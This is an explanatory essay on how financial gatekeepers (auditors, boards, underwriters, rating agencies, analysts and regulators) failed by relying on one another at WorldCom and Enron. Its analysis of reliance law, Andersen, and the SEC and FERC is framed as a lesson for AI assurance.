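# How layers of financial gatekeepers failed by relying on one another, from Enron and Wirecard to the assurance of AI

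## Who checks a company's accounts, and when each may rely on another

Companies that sell shares or bonds to the public must publish accounts, which their own managers write. An investor cannot visit the warehouses or telephone the banks to check them, so other parties examine the company, some on investors' behalf and some for their own purposes. This works well enough at most companies in most years, but in some large frauds it failed completely. The American energy trader Enron, the German payments company Wirecard and the New York money manager Bernard Madoff each passed years of examination before they collapsed.

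One explanation is that the examiners relied on one another, meaning that each took another's word that it had checked something instead of checking it themselves. Two rival explanations don't involve reliance. The company may have paid the examiners well enough that they preferred not to look, or they may have looked and its managers skilfully deceived them. These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, since the examiners signed off in every case, but they call for different remedies. The same question now arises for AI models, whose makers, testers and customers also work from one another's statements.

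### The parties and who pays them

| Party | What it examines | Whom it answers to | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Writes the accounts and runs the company's internal controls | The board | The company |
| Board and its audit committee | Management's reports; the committee, a small group of directors, oversees the audit | Shareholders | The company |
| External auditor | A sample of the records behind the annual accounts | Shareholders and the investing public | The company |
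| Lenders | Whether the borrower can repay | Their own owners | The borrower, through interest and fees |
| Rating agencies | How likely the company is to default on its debt | Investors who use the ratings, in principle | Usually the company that issues the debt |
| Analysts | Published accounts and business prospects | Their employer, often an investment bank | Their employer |
| Securities regulator | Whether company filings meet the law | The legislature | The state, often out of fees on the industry |

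Investment banks also act as underwriters, buying a company's new shares or bonds and reselling them to the public. The same bank may lend to a company, underwrite its securities and employ an analyst who covers it, all at the same time.

Most of the money in the last column comes from the company being examined. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch) lists this dependence among the system's well-known flaws. The law tries hardest to offset it for auditors. In a 1984 case discussed in *Differentiating Gatekeepers* (Laby, 2006), the US Supreme Court contrasted the lawyer, a loyal advocate for the client, with the auditor, a "public watchdog" who must be independent of the client even though the client pays the bill.

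The parties also differ in their access to primary evidence, meaning records that come directly from a source the company does not control. An auditor can write to the company's bank and receive a reply directly from it, which is called a third-party confirmation. A lender can put a similar right in the loan contract. An analyst mostly has the published accounts and whatever managers choose to say on a conference call.

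### Gatekeepers and their reputations

Legal scholars call many of these outside parties gatekeepers. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who are "not the primary authors or beneficiaries of misconduct" but might be able to prevent it by withholding their support. For example, an American public company cannot release its annual report without an accountant's signature, so the accountant can stop the report by refusing to sign. A gatekeeper in this sense is a party outside management whose approval a company needs and who can withhold it. Laby uses a wider definition that includes advisers and parties who monitor after the fact. The narrower definition is useful because it lets us ask of any fraud who could have refused approval, and when.

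In the traditional account, investors trust a gatekeeper whom the company pays because they can work out that it would expect to lose more by letting a fraud through than it earns from the fee. If *F* is the fee, *L* is the loss in lawsuits and reputation if the fraud is exposed, and *p* is the chance of exposure, a rational firm refuses to let the fraud through whenever *pL* is larger than *F*. Suppose an audit firm has 1,000 clients who each pay 2 million a year. A scandal that drives away one client in ten costs it 200 million a year. Even if the chance of exposure is only one in twenty, the expected loss is 10 million in the first year alone, five times the fee at stake.

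One problem with this is that the partner who signs may have one client that makes up most of his practice, while all the partners share the firm's reputation. Laby also objects on psychological grounds that people who work to promote a client's ends judge the client favorably without noticing, and that calculating costs can't correct a bias they are unaware of. He therefore expects lawyers and other advisers to make worse gatekeepers than auditors, with underwriters somewhere in between.

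The calculation also assumes that the firm that misses a fraud takes the blame. But a bank that relied on audited accounts when it made a loan can say afterwards that the auditor got them wrong, and much of *L* then falls on the auditor. The reputation argument is therefore strongest for the party that others rely on, and weaker for those relying on it.

### What the law lets each party take on trust

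Relying on an audit can still be proper. If every bank in a bond sale repeated the audit, the company would pay for the same work repeatedly, and the sale would take months. Justice Lewis Powell of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1981 that, almost by definition, "it is reasonable to rely on financial statements certified by public accountants". He thought such reliance was essential to bank lending and securities trading, and that accountants should answer for their own failures.

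American securities law builds this in. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which stands in the U.S. Code as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, concerns the document that a company files before it sells securities to the public. If that document contains an untrue statement of a material fact, buyers can sue the people who signed it, the directors, the underwriters, and the accountants for the parts they certified. The company itself cannot plead that it was careful. The others can, and what they have to prove depends on who vouched for the false passage:

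- For a passage that no expert vouched for, a defendant must show that it had, "after reasonable investigation, reasonable ground to believe" the passage was true.
- For a passage that rests on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts, a defendant other than that expert need only show that it had "no reasonable ground to believe" the passage was untrue, and did not believe so. The statute asks for no investigation. It treats copies of public official documents in the same way.
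- The expert must have investigated its own part.

The standard throughout is what "a prudent man in the management of his own property" would do. Lawyers call these provisions the due diligence defences. In effect, the statute requires the auditor to examine the annual accounts and lets the directors and underwriters rely on the auditor's opinion.

Company law protects directors in a similar way. Under section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law of Delaware, the state where many large American companies are incorporated, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers, or on outside experts. To rely on an expert, a director must reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. A director who knows that a report is wrong is not relying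 on it in good faith. The Delaware rule also does not settle a claim under section 11. When a director of the telecommunications company WorldCom defended such a claim by saying he had relied on experts, shareholders replied that he had ignored warning signs, according to Quimbee's *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*.

Auditors also rely on other auditors. A group with subsidiaries in thirty countries often has several audit firms, and the lead firm signs an opinion on the whole group's accounts. American standards have long let the lead firm either take responsibility for another firm's work or state in its report which part the other firm audited. International standards make the lead firm responsible for all the work. Under both sets of standards, the lead firm must satisfy itself that the other firm is competent and independent. Still, a distant subsidiary's bank balance may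 be included in the group's accounts even though nobody from the lead firm has seen a letter from the bank.

### WorldCom and the limits of reliance

WorldCom paid other networks to carry its customers' traffic, and these "line costs" made up about half its expenses. In April 2001 its senior managers began moving part of them into the accounts for capital spending, as if the company had spent the money on equipment. The first transfer was $771 million. A few weeks later WorldCom sold $11.9 billion of bonds using a registration statement that included the quarter's false figures. The company admitted the transfers in June 2002 and filed for bankruptcy in July.

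Bondholders sued the underwriters, who asked the court to rule before trial that they had been entitled to rely on WorldCom's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Cote (2004), a federal judge in New York, refused in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*. According to her opinion, every underwriter in the 2001 bond sale stated that it had relied on the checks of the two lead banks, Salomon Smith Barney and J.P. Morgan. The lead banks read board minutes and public filings, and questioned WorldCom's finance chief, Scott Sullivan, and Andersen by telephone. Sullivan did not mention the $771 million, and Andersen, which did not know of it, reported no accounting concerns.

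Cote accepted that underwriters may rely on an audit of annual accounts, but held that their reliance "may not be blind". It ends at a red flag, a fact that should make a reasonable checker stop relying on others and investigate for itself. The bondholders pointed to WorldCom's ratio of line costs to revenue, which they calculated to be well below that of its closest competitors, AT&T and Sprint, in a fiercely competitive market. The underwriters objected that these figures were public and that nobody else had seen fraud in them. Cote answered that they still had to apply their own expertise to public information, so they could not rely on everyone else's silence. She also rejected their proposal that only "clear and direct notice" of an accounting problem should count. A jury could find that the ratio called for an investigation even though the accounts had been audited. It could find the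 same about WorldCom's assets, since AT&T and Sprint had written down their core networks in 2000 and WorldCom had not.

Cote did not accept every red flag the bondholders put forward. The chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had borrowed heavily against his WorldCom shares and faced ruin if the price fell, and the banks knew far more about this than the public did. Cote held that this was not a red flag, because a motive to cheat gave no reason to think the accounts were false without some sign that Ebbers was untrustworthy. That seems generous to banks that had themselves demanded more collateral from him, but it shows that a red flag under section 11 has to bear on whether the statements are true.

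The quarterly figures were different because nobody had audited them. Andersen had supplied comfort letters, in which an auditor reports that a limited review found nothing wrong. Such a review collects no primary evidence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator, had explained in 1979 that a review of this kind does not test answers by "inspection, observation, or confirmation". Andersen's worksheet for the first quarter of 2000 was an eleven-page checklist, and the box for reading the draft report's financial statements was blank. Cote ruled that a comfort letter is important evidence of diligence but cannot establish it alone. Underwriters must reasonably investigate unaudited figures even if doing so would not have uncovered the fraud, because otherwise nobody can know what an investigation would have found.

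The underwriters warned that if more checking were required, they would have to hire accountants to redo every audit. Cote replied that they could do much more than collect a letter without going that far. In one precedent she cites, underwriters of the software company Toolworks found a memorandum about a backdated sales contract. They demanded an explanation from the auditor, insisted on written confirmation of particular contracts and asked other accounting firms about the method. An appeals court found this reasonable. But on a later batch of large sales they did little more than accept the company's assurances, and the same court ruled that a trial should decide whether that was reasonable.

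A more practical complaint is that underwriters have too little time to investigate. Since the 1980s large companies have been able to register securities in advance and sell them within days, and in 1997 the legal scholar John Coffee doubted that underwriters still performed their classic gatekeeping role. The SEC had already heard this complaint and declined to relax the duty. Cote also concluded that the new methods had not changed the standard.

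Some of the banks' conduct at WorldCom looks more like being paid not to look than like relying on other gatekeepers. Several banks had downgraded the company in their internal ratings in February 2001. WorldCom then told them that only banks that joined its new credit line could underwrite the bonds, and that a commitment of at least $800 million would earn a leading role. J.P. Morgan made the commitment, quietly bought protection against a WorldCom default, and marketed the bonds to investors. When bankers noticed that Andersen's 2001 letter lacked its usual assurance about accounting principles, one advised against pressing the point because "WorldCom's a bear to deal with on that subject".

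WorldCom's managers also deceived Andersen by hiding the transfers, though how deep the deception went is open to question. The company's internal auditors missed the transfers in a review that ended around January 2002. That May, an unfamiliar phrase, "prepaid capacity", came up in a meeting, and one internal auditor with access to the ledgers traced the transfers within hours. Accounting Today's *andersen still on hook for worldcom* reports that Cote, in a separate opinion, thought a jury could find in Andersen's work "an egregious refusal to see the obvious". The two opinions decided what a jury should hear, not whether anyone was liable. By then Citigroup, the owner of Salomon Smith Barney, had settled for $2.575 billion.

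### An invented example: 100 million in the bank

Theorists were slow to study how gatekeepers rely on each other. Tuch points out in *Multiple Gatekeepers* that earlier work assumed either a single gatekeeper or several who could each stop a fraud alone. A made-up company, Harrow, shows what this assumption leaves out.

Harrow reports 100 million in an account at a foreign bank. Its finance director gives the auditor a PDF of a bank statement, and the auditor signs the accounts. The audit committee and a lender both accept the balance because the auditor did, and the lender grants Harrow a loan. A rating agency reads the audited accounts, notes the recent loan from a respectable bank, and gives Harrow a good rating. An analyst repeats the balance and cites the rating.

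```
finance director's PDF
  └─ auditor
       ├─ audit committee
       └─ lender
            └─ rating agency
                 └─ analyst
```

The five parties would hold the same documents whether the money existed or the finance director had made the PDF on his own computer. The parties therefore cannot tell from these documents which is true, even by pooling them, and adding fifty more parties at the bottom would not help. The PDF is a common source, which means that several checks rest on it and fail together if it is false.

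The chain becomes sound if the auditor looks up the bank's address independently, writes to the bank, and gets a reply directly from it. If the money is missing, the reply will differ from the PDF, and the auditor will refuse to sign. The four parties below will then never receive the clean opinion they were going to rely on, even though they have still checked nothing themselves. But if the finance director supplies the address and a friend of his answers the letter, the "confirmation" still comes from the common source.

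It also matters who obtains the evidence and whether the others hear of it. If the lender, rather than the auditor, writes to the bank, learns the truth and declines to lend without saying why, the lender is safe, but the auditor and the audit committee go on as before. J.P. Morgan had only doubts about WorldCom, not a bank letter, but those doubts also stayed private, because J.P. Morgan arranged its hedging so that neither WorldCom nor rival banks would notice.

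The problem gets worse over time if the reliance becomes circular. A careful lender may renew Harrow's loan because the auditor signed the accounts, and the next year the auditor may take comfort from that renewal. Both then have an extra reason for confidence, although neither has heard from the bank.

The legal rules would probably protect the members of Harrow's audit committee, who relied in good faith on a competent auditor, but they would not protect the auditor itself. Suppose the lender had also underwritten Harrow's bonds, and that Harrow was borrowing 40 million from it at 9 percent while the 100 million abroad earned 1 percent. Harrow would be paying 3.6 million a year in interest rather than using money that earned 1 million. There may be an innocent reason, such as a tax charge on bringing the money home, but a prudent person would ask. The lender could make the loan conditional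 on Harrow first moving 50 million into an account at the lender's own bank, where it could see the money arrive.

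## Enron: the board, the auditor, the banks, the rating agencies and the regulators

Enron began by owning pipelines and power plants, and during the 1990s it moved into trading energy contracts. Trading required large lines of credit, because Enron had to settle its contracts at the end of every business day. It could borrow cheaply only while the rating agencies rated its debt investment grade, meaning that they thought default unlikely. But trading made its earnings swing from quarter to quarter, and its power plants took years to pay off. Its managers therefore looked for ways to report steadier profits, more cash and less debt. By October 2000, about $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets were held by affiliated companies that it left out of its accounts. In December 2001 Enron, then the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, filed for bankruptcy.

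Three inquiries in 2002 worked out who had approved what. A special committee of Enron's own board, chaired by William Powers, published the first, the Powers Report, in February. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) drew on staff interviews with 13 past and present directors. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002) then examined the regulators, analysts and rating agencies.

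### How the partnerships worked

Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could leave a special purpose entity (a company set up for one narrow task) out of its accounts if an outside investor supplied at least 3 percent of the entity's capital and controlled it. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, offered to act as the outside investor. In 1999 he set up two investment partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, which he managed and partly owned. The other investors included banks, pension funds and insurers. By the end of that year Enron had sold LJM2 seven poorly performing assets, moving debt off its books and reporting the proceeds as earnings and cash. In May 2000 managers told the board's Finance Committee that LJM2 had brought Enron over $200 million in earnings and over $2 billion in cash. More than once, Enron later bought an asset back from a partnership at a higher price,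 which makes the original sale look more like a loan, with the price difference as interest.

The partnerships also sold Enron something like insurance. In each of four deals called the Raptors, LJM2 put $30 million into a new entity, which Enron backed mostly with its own shares and contracts on them. The entity promised to pay Enron if certain Enron investments lost value, an arrangement called a hedge. Enron could then report the promised payment as a gain that cancelled out the loss. But within six months LJM2 took back its $30 million plus about $10 million in profit, which left the entity with little except claims on Enron's shares. To cover a $120 million loss, the entity would need two million Enron shares at $60 each or three million at $40, and all of them would come from Enron. "Enron was hedging risk with itself," the Powers committee wrote. Enron still used the Raptors to keep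 losses of almost $1 billion out of its earnings in a single year. In October 2001, with its share price falling and its auditor no longer supporting the accounting, Enron ended the Raptors, took a charge of about $710 million and cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Investors sold, the rating agencies downgraded Enron, and it went bankrupt within two months.

### The board and the controls it counted on

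Enron's code of conduct forbade employees to profit from a company that did business with Enron, but the chief executive, Kenneth Lay, could waive the rule. He waived it for Fastow and asked the board to ratify the waiver, which it did by telephone on 28 June 1999. The directors had received the proposal by fax three days earlier, and it had not gone through the Finance Committee, which normally examined such proposals first. The board approved LJM1 in a one-hour call that also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East.

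LJM1's first deal was a hedge on shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. Enron had bought the shares for $10 million, and by then they were worth about $300 million. Managers told the board that LJM1 would protect this gain "at no cost to Enron" and would pay Enron $50 million in cash. The board could have asked why an investor would pay to insure a volatile stock.

When subcommittee staff asked why the board had moved so fast, directors cited an outside accounting firm's opinion that the deal was fair. But the papers for the June meeting did not mention that opinion, and the directors could not have relied on it then because PricewaterhouseCoopers only delivered it in August, after Enron had completed the deal. This should make us careful with the rest of their testimony, especially since the law protects directors who reasonably relied on experts, which gave them a reason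 to remember doing so.

In October 1999 the Finance Committee approved LJM2 in a 90-minute meeting, and the full board approved it the next day. A day later, the investment bank Merrill Lynch released the document offering LJM2 to investors. No director recalled asking for a copy. Herbert Winokur, the Finance Committee's chairman, testified that he had counted on Enron's outside law firm, Vinson & Elkins, to raise any problem with it. Another director, Robert Belfer, received the document in the post as a potential investor and threw it away unread. The document named two of Fastow's subordinates, Michael Kopper and Ben Glisan, as principals of LJM2, though neither had a waiver, and advertised their inside access to Enron as a reason to invest.

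Most directors said the conflict of interest had not troubled them because Enron had controls. The first LJM1 proposal contained none. Enron added controls over the following 16 months, and the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later compared each one with what people did.

| Control | Date promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, approves every deal; from 2000 the chief risk officer, Richard Buy, does too | October 1999 and October 2000 | Both said they reviewed and signed, but they considered only narrow procedural or risk questions, and neither asked whether a deal was fair to Enron |
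| The president, Jeffrey Skilling, approves every deal | October 2000 | Skilling testified that he had no such duty; a company lawyer tried several times to get his signature and failed |
| The Audit Committee reviews the deals every year | October 2000 (first review held that February) | Two reviews, each lasting 15 to 30 minutes |
| The Finance Committee reviews the deals every quarter | October 2000 | One review, in February 2001 |
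| The Compensation Committee reviews Fastow's income from LJM once | October 2000 | The chairman asked twice for figures on all top officers, without naming Fastow, and gave up |

The first two controls depended on paperwork. Before each deal, Enron staff had to complete a deal approval sheet with the main terms and an LJM approval sheet, a checklist meant to secure a fair price. The Powers committee found deals with no sheets, sheets without the required signatures, and deals that closed before anyone had completed the sheets. In at least 13 instances, the negotiators on both sides reported to Fastow, who sometimes pressed them to get better terms for LJM.

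Anyone who opened the files could have seen the gaps. The sheets were typically only a few pages long, but the Audit Committee's members admitted that they had never asked for one. At the first annual review, they used a one-page list of eight deals, each described in ten words or fewer. The second list, in February 2001, was two pages long. Its largest entry was $127 million for "Raptors I, II, III, IV", though the directors later insisted that they had known of only three Raptors.

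All these reviews also relied on information from Enron's management. Causey presented the lists, Fastow described the benefits, and the directors had routine contact with fewer than a dozen senior officers. They did not ask for documents written for other readers. In May 2000 managers told the Finance Committee that LJM2 expected to return about 18 percent a year to its investors. That October the partnerships claimed 69 percent in their own annual report. LJM earned its returns at Enron's expense, so Fastow had a reason to play down the figure to Enron and play it up to investors. Comparing the two figures would have been a useful test, but no director requested the partnerships' report.

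Winokur also took a lack of information as reassurance. When he received no quarterly report for the May 2001 meeting, he assumed there had been no deals. In August he heard that Fastow had sold his interest in LJM and concluded that the reviews could stop. Kopper had bought the interest, but nobody asked who the buyer was.

In October 2001 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Fastow had made more than $7 million from LJM. The board finally told two directors, Charles LeMaistre and John Duncan, to telephone him and ask how much he had made. Fastow said that he had received $45 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes, and the board put Fastow on leave the next day.

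### Sherron Watkins's warning

On 15 August 2001, the day after Skilling resigned, Enron vice president Sherron Watkins wrote to Lay that she was "incredibly nervous" about accounting scandals, and singled out the Raptors. She also anticipated the defence everyone would later use, that many accountants, including Andersen's, had "blessed the accounting treatment". She wrote that this would not protect Enron once the public understood the deals.

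Vinson & Elkins looked into her concerns and reported to the board on 8 October that its preliminary investigation had found nothing worth pursuing. By the directors' account, Enron's officers said the concerns came from an anonymous employee and were about LJM and related parties. No one mentioned the Raptors. The directors did not ask for her name, and they saw neither her letter nor the law firm's report until Enron had begun to collapse. Lay had the letter and took part in both discussions.

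The law firm was an awkward choice of investigator. Winokur's committee had heard two years earlier that the same firm had reviewed the document offering LJM2 to investors. If so, the board was relying on lawyers who could not have raised concerns about LJM without criticising their own work. The board also had not read Watkins's letter and heard only the firm's conclusion about it, so it could not tell which of her questions the lawyers had examined.

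In August, Watkins also described the problem to an Andersen partner outside the firm's Enron team, and this may have had more effect. By September, Andersen had changed its opinion on the Raptors, whether or not because of her call.

### Andersen

Unlike the other outside parties, Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had regular access to the company's records. It also had doubts from the start. In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, a member of the firm's Professional Standards Group, wrote to David Duncan, the partner in charge of Enron, that a fund run by Fastow, the finance chief, was a terrible idea. He saw "conflicts galore" and wondered why any sane director would approve it. Duncan replied that he "couldn't agree more". He added that Andersen would go along only if the chief executive, the general counsel and the board approved, and that Fastow had accepted this condition.

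The board approved four weeks later, and directors afterwards cited Andersen as their reason for confidence. Lord Wakeham, a director and chartered accountant, told Senate staff he had believed Enron's practices were within the rules because Andersen had approved them. Andersen had itself waited for the board's decision, so each was relying on the other. The lender and auditor of the invented company Harrow also relied on each other, but Harrow's lender honestly thought the auditor had checked. Andersen's experts expected a sensible board to say no. When the board said yes after an hour, Andersen had reason to suspect that it had not thought about the matter, but accepted the approval anyway. Andersen seems to have wanted someone else to take responsibility for the decision more than it wanted a second opinion.

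Andersen had an accounting objection of its own. The partnerships could stay off Enron's books only if Fastow did not control them, and he argued that he did not, because the other investors could remove him. Andersen approved the arrangement, although it noted in an internal memorandum that removing him would take large majorities in two separate votes, which was "at the very upper limit of what may be acceptable".

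Accounts differ on how much of this reached the directors. At a meeting in London in February 1999, Andersen gave the Audit Committee a page rating Enron's main accounting issues as high risk. In his handwritten notes for the meeting, Duncan wrote that Andersen was "on board with all of these, but many push limits". Thomas Bauer, another partner at the meeting, confirmed through his lawyer that Duncan had told the committee this. The committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor, did not remember the words "push limits". He testified that whenever the committee asked Andersen how it felt about the deals, "the usual expression was one of comfort".

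Both men could be right, because an auditor can tell a committee that an accounting method is risky but that it supports the method, and the committee can remember only the support. In London, Andersen did not propose a change, and no director asked for another firm's view. Charles Elson, an expert on corporate governance who testified to the subcommittee, called a briefing of this kind "a giant red flag". That seems right, since the directors relied on Andersen, and Andersen was telling them where its support was weakest. Andersen repeated the briefing once or twice a year until 2001.

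Andersen was blunter internally. It placed Enron in its maximum risk category in 1999 and 2000, and its partners wrote of "form over substance transactions". In early February 2001, 14 senior partners met to decide whether to keep the client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, how much he earned from LJM and what the directors thought of the deals. One summary of the meeting describes part of Enron's reported profit as "intelligent gambling". They kept the client because they thought they had the right people and procedures to manage the risk. About a week later, the Audit Committee spent 15 to 30 minutes on the same LJM deals.

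Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting. It had also helped to design some of the deals, including the Raptors, so it was auditing its own advice. Reliance on the board explains little of Andersen's conduct, because the partners knew of the conflict, disliked it and had the standing to refuse. The fees offer a simpler explanation, though no one admits in the emails that money decided the matter.

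### Banks, rating agencies and analysts

Some banks were not deceived by Enron's accounts, because they had helped to shape them. In a prepay, a customer pays in advance for gas that the seller will deliver over several years. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Enron's prepays were in effect loans. Enron recorded the money as cash from operations and the obligation to repay as a trading liability, so its trading business appeared to produce cash that Enron had borrowed. Investigators estimated the total at $7 billion to $8 billion. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, emails and sales presentations that came out at hearings in July 2002 showed financial institutions structuring and marketing such deals.

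An earlier arrangement, Whitewing, also disguised borrowing. In 1997 outside investors put $500 million into this affiliate, most of it borrowed from an entity related to Citibank. Enron gave Whitewing preferred shares instead of a promissory note, called the money equity, and spent it without reporting any new debt. Merrill Lynch marketed LJM2 and also took part in a supposed purchase of interests in three power barges in Nigeria, which the committee cited as a possible sale in name only.

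A bank that designs a loan to look like a trade is helping to create a false figure that others will rely on, and it does not need to learn from the auditor what the deal is. But the lenders and bond buyers who had no part in these deals saw only the published result.

The rating agencies kept Enron at investment grade until four days before its bankruptcy. They said they relied mainly on companies' public filings, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Report Reveals "Systemic and Catastrophic Failure" of Financial Oversight in Enron Case* (2002), and Enron's filings included the accounts Andersen had audited. Beyond the filings, the agencies generally accepted what Enron's officers told them.

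Analysts at Standard & Poor's told Senate staff that they had not read Enron's proxy statement, the public document that a company sends to shareholders before their annual meeting, and did not know everything it contained. Footnote 16 to Enron's accounts for 2000 covered a series of deals with an unnamed "Related Party", and the proxy statement showed that Fastow, Enron's finance chief, was behind it. Reading the proxy statement would not have revealed the Raptors' true condition, but it would have given the analysts reason to ask why he was on the other side of Enron's deals.

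The Wall Street analysts who recommended shares had even less excuse. When news of Enron's financial misdeeds first broke, all 15 analysts the committee studied were telling investors to buy. Three weeks later, Fastow had left, the SEC was investigating, and Enron had said it would correct its accounts for the past four and a half years, yet 10 of the 15 still said buy. The bad news was public by then, so neither deception nor trust in the auditor can explain the advice. The analysts' employers wanted Enron's investment banking business, which makes this the clearest case at Enron of people being paid not to look.

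At least one investor drew a different conclusion from the same filings. In an interview at TIAA-CREF, a large pension manager, committee staff learned of an institution that had kept Enron out of its actively managed portfolio as early as 1998 because Enron had so many off-balance-sheet entities and its filings were so complex. This decision protected the institution's clients but gave the other gatekeepers no reason to re-examine Enron.

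### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC reads a selection of companies' filings and leaves the auditing of their accounts to private firms. It reviewed Enron's annual reports for 1991, 1995, 1996 and 1997, and no later ones. Its review of the 1996 report took three days and produced no comments.

The SEC did not review Enron's reports for the years after 1997 because of a scheduling rule. It aimed to review each company's report once every three years, counting from the end of the previous review. It finished reviewing Enron's 1997 report in February 1999, so the next review was due in 2002. In between, Enron's reported revenue rose from $40 billion in 1999 to $100 billion in 2000. SEC staff told the Governmental Affairs Committee that their other criteria would not have led them to review the 2000 report either.

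The SEC knew that the auditors it relied on were becoming less reliable. Companies corrected 270 sets of accounts in 2001, compared with three in 1981. In 1998 its chairman, Arthur Levitt, had publicly accused managers, auditors and analysts of playing "a game of nods and winks". The SEC formed a task force on suspicious earnings, but its procedures otherwise stayed much the same.

Reviewing Enron's annual report for 2000 might not have saved the company. The committee's staff thought that footnote 16 and several other passages would have led a reviewer to ask questions. But Enron filed the report in April 2001, so a review at normal speed could have done little more than hasten the collapse. Much of the fraud also involved inflated values and off-balance-sheet entities, which nobody could have detected from the filing alone.

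The SEC had a better opportunity ten years earlier. In 1991 Enron asked the SEC's staff not to object to a change in how its new gas trading unit recorded profits. Under the usual method, a ten-year contract that earns $1 million a year adds $1 million to profit each year. Enron wanted to use mark-to-market accounting, which meant recording the estimated value of all ten years on the day it signed the contract, then adjusting the figure as prices moved. Public markets supply the prices for short contracts, but Enron would have to estimate them for long and complicated ones with its own models, so an optimistic assumption about gas prices in the tenth year would increase the profit it recorded in the first.

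Enron attached a letter in which Andersen called the method preferable. In January 1992 the SEC's chief accountant agreed not to object, citing Enron's assurances that it would use objective data and that independent auditors could verify part of the calculation. The SEC had no procedure for checking whether the auditors did so. Enron replied that it would apply the method to 1991 as well, a year earlier than the SEC had agreed, and the SEC apparently did not answer. By 2000 trading gains that Enron had not yet received made up more than half of its originally reported pre-tax profit of $1.41 billion.

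This letter is better evidence of reliance than the directors' testimony because the SEC wrote it nine years before the collapse, when it had no failure to explain. The SEC named the auditor's work as a safeguard and then did not follow it up, and the auditor was the same firm that had recommended the method.

### The wind farm exemption

The two rival explanations explain little in a smaller matter involving the SEC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), because Enron was neither agency's client and told one of them openly what it wanted. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, administered by the SEC, restricted companies that owned gas or electric utilities. A 1978 law, administered by FERC, gave economic benefits to some power producers, including certain wind farms, and required utilities to buy their output at higher rates. A wind farm qualified only if utilities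 and their parent companies owned no more than half of it.

Enron owned wind farms, and in 1997 it also bought a utility, Portland General Electric. To keep the benefits it sold a half interest in the wind farms to a company called RADR. Prosecutors later alleged that Fastow and Kopper controlled RADR and profited from the sale. In 2000 Enron set about buying the wind farms back, which would have put it over the limit. It kept the benefits in four steps:

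1. FERC's rules made an exception for an owner that the SEC had exempted from the 1935 act under either of two particular provisions.
2. FERC did not wait for the SEC to decide. It treated an application made in good faith as sufficient unless the SEC turned it down.
3. Enron applied to the SEC on 14 April 2000. It was already exempt from the 1935 act under a third provision, which did not count for FERC's purposes, so it needed nothing from the SEC except a pending application.
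4. Enron notified FERC that it had applied in good faith. If the utility that bought the power did not object, FERC accepted such notices without reviewing them.

Enron told SEC staff that it wanted to avoid FERC's ownership rule. It also suggested that the SEC need not rule while Enron was trying to sell Portland General, since it would no longer need the exemption after a sale. The staff denied agreeing to wait but gave priority to reviewing the sale. The sale fell through in April 2001. Enron asked for a ruling in July, agreed on another sale in October, and went bankrupt in December. In March 2002 Southern California Edison, which was paying the higher rates under long-term contracts, formally opposed the application. In October 2002, two and a half years after Enron applied, the SEC had still not ruled and the wind farms still had their benefits.

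Staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs asked the SEC and FERC about Enron's good faith. SEC staff replied that FERC had chosen to rely on good-faith applications, so it was up to FERC to decide whether this one met its standard. FERC staff replied that Enron had filed the application with the SEC, and that FERC would be second-guessing a sister agency if it judged the matter first. Staff at both agencies said they had never discussed the application with each other.

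Each answer is reasonable on its own. FERC did not want to duplicate the SEC's work, and the SEC had no rule on good faith to apply. But neither agency examined the condition on which the benefits depended, and a telephone call between them would have revealed the gap. This is a clearer case of misplaced reliance than the board's trust in Andersen, because here there was not even a careless check to rely on.

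The call might also have brought out the sale to RADR, which Enron had described in a 1997 filing with FERC. Enron's application to the SEC did not address who owned the wind farms, so the SEC was reviewing the exemption request without a description of the transaction behind it.

Electricity customers may have paid Enron more than it was entitled to collect. The committee's staff claimed little beyond that, and wrote that an earlier SEC review would "not necessarily (or even likely)" have uncovered the accounting misdeeds behind the sale and repurchase. The wind farms are therefore good evidence that two agencies can let a check go undone even when neither has anything to gain, but weak evidence about why Enron's accounts stayed false for so long.

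### Fees, deception and reliance

One argument is that fees were the main cause, because by the late 1990s they had grown while the fear of being caught had shrunk. Andersen earned more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. State boards lacked the resources to monitor accountants, and the profession's trade association rarely disciplined established firms. Directors risked little personally if they were careless. Enron also paid its directors about $350,000 each in 2000, more than twice the average at large American companies, and several had other financial ties to the company.

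Every major accounting firm had at least one client with a large fraud in those years. This supports the explanation based on fees, because it suggests that the cause lay partly in the auditing business and not only in Enron's skill or Andersen's Houston office. But the SEC and FERC earned nothing by approving what Enron wanted. The committee's staff also thought the rating agencies were free of the conflicts that analysts faced, although companies usually pay for their own ratings. Fees therefore help explain the failures of Andersen, the analysts and the banks that arranged the disguised loans, but the explanation fits the regulators and rating agencies less well.

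The directors said they had been deceived. John Duncan testified that managers did not "tell the truth" and that Andersen had known of problems and kept quiet. Winokur said that nobody could blame the directors for failing to fix what others had concealed. They had a point, since by their account nobody told them that LJM2 would get its money back from each Raptor within six months, that the Raptors had run into trouble within months, or that Andersen had raised repeated concerns about the vehicles. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations accepted that managers had misled the board in some instances.

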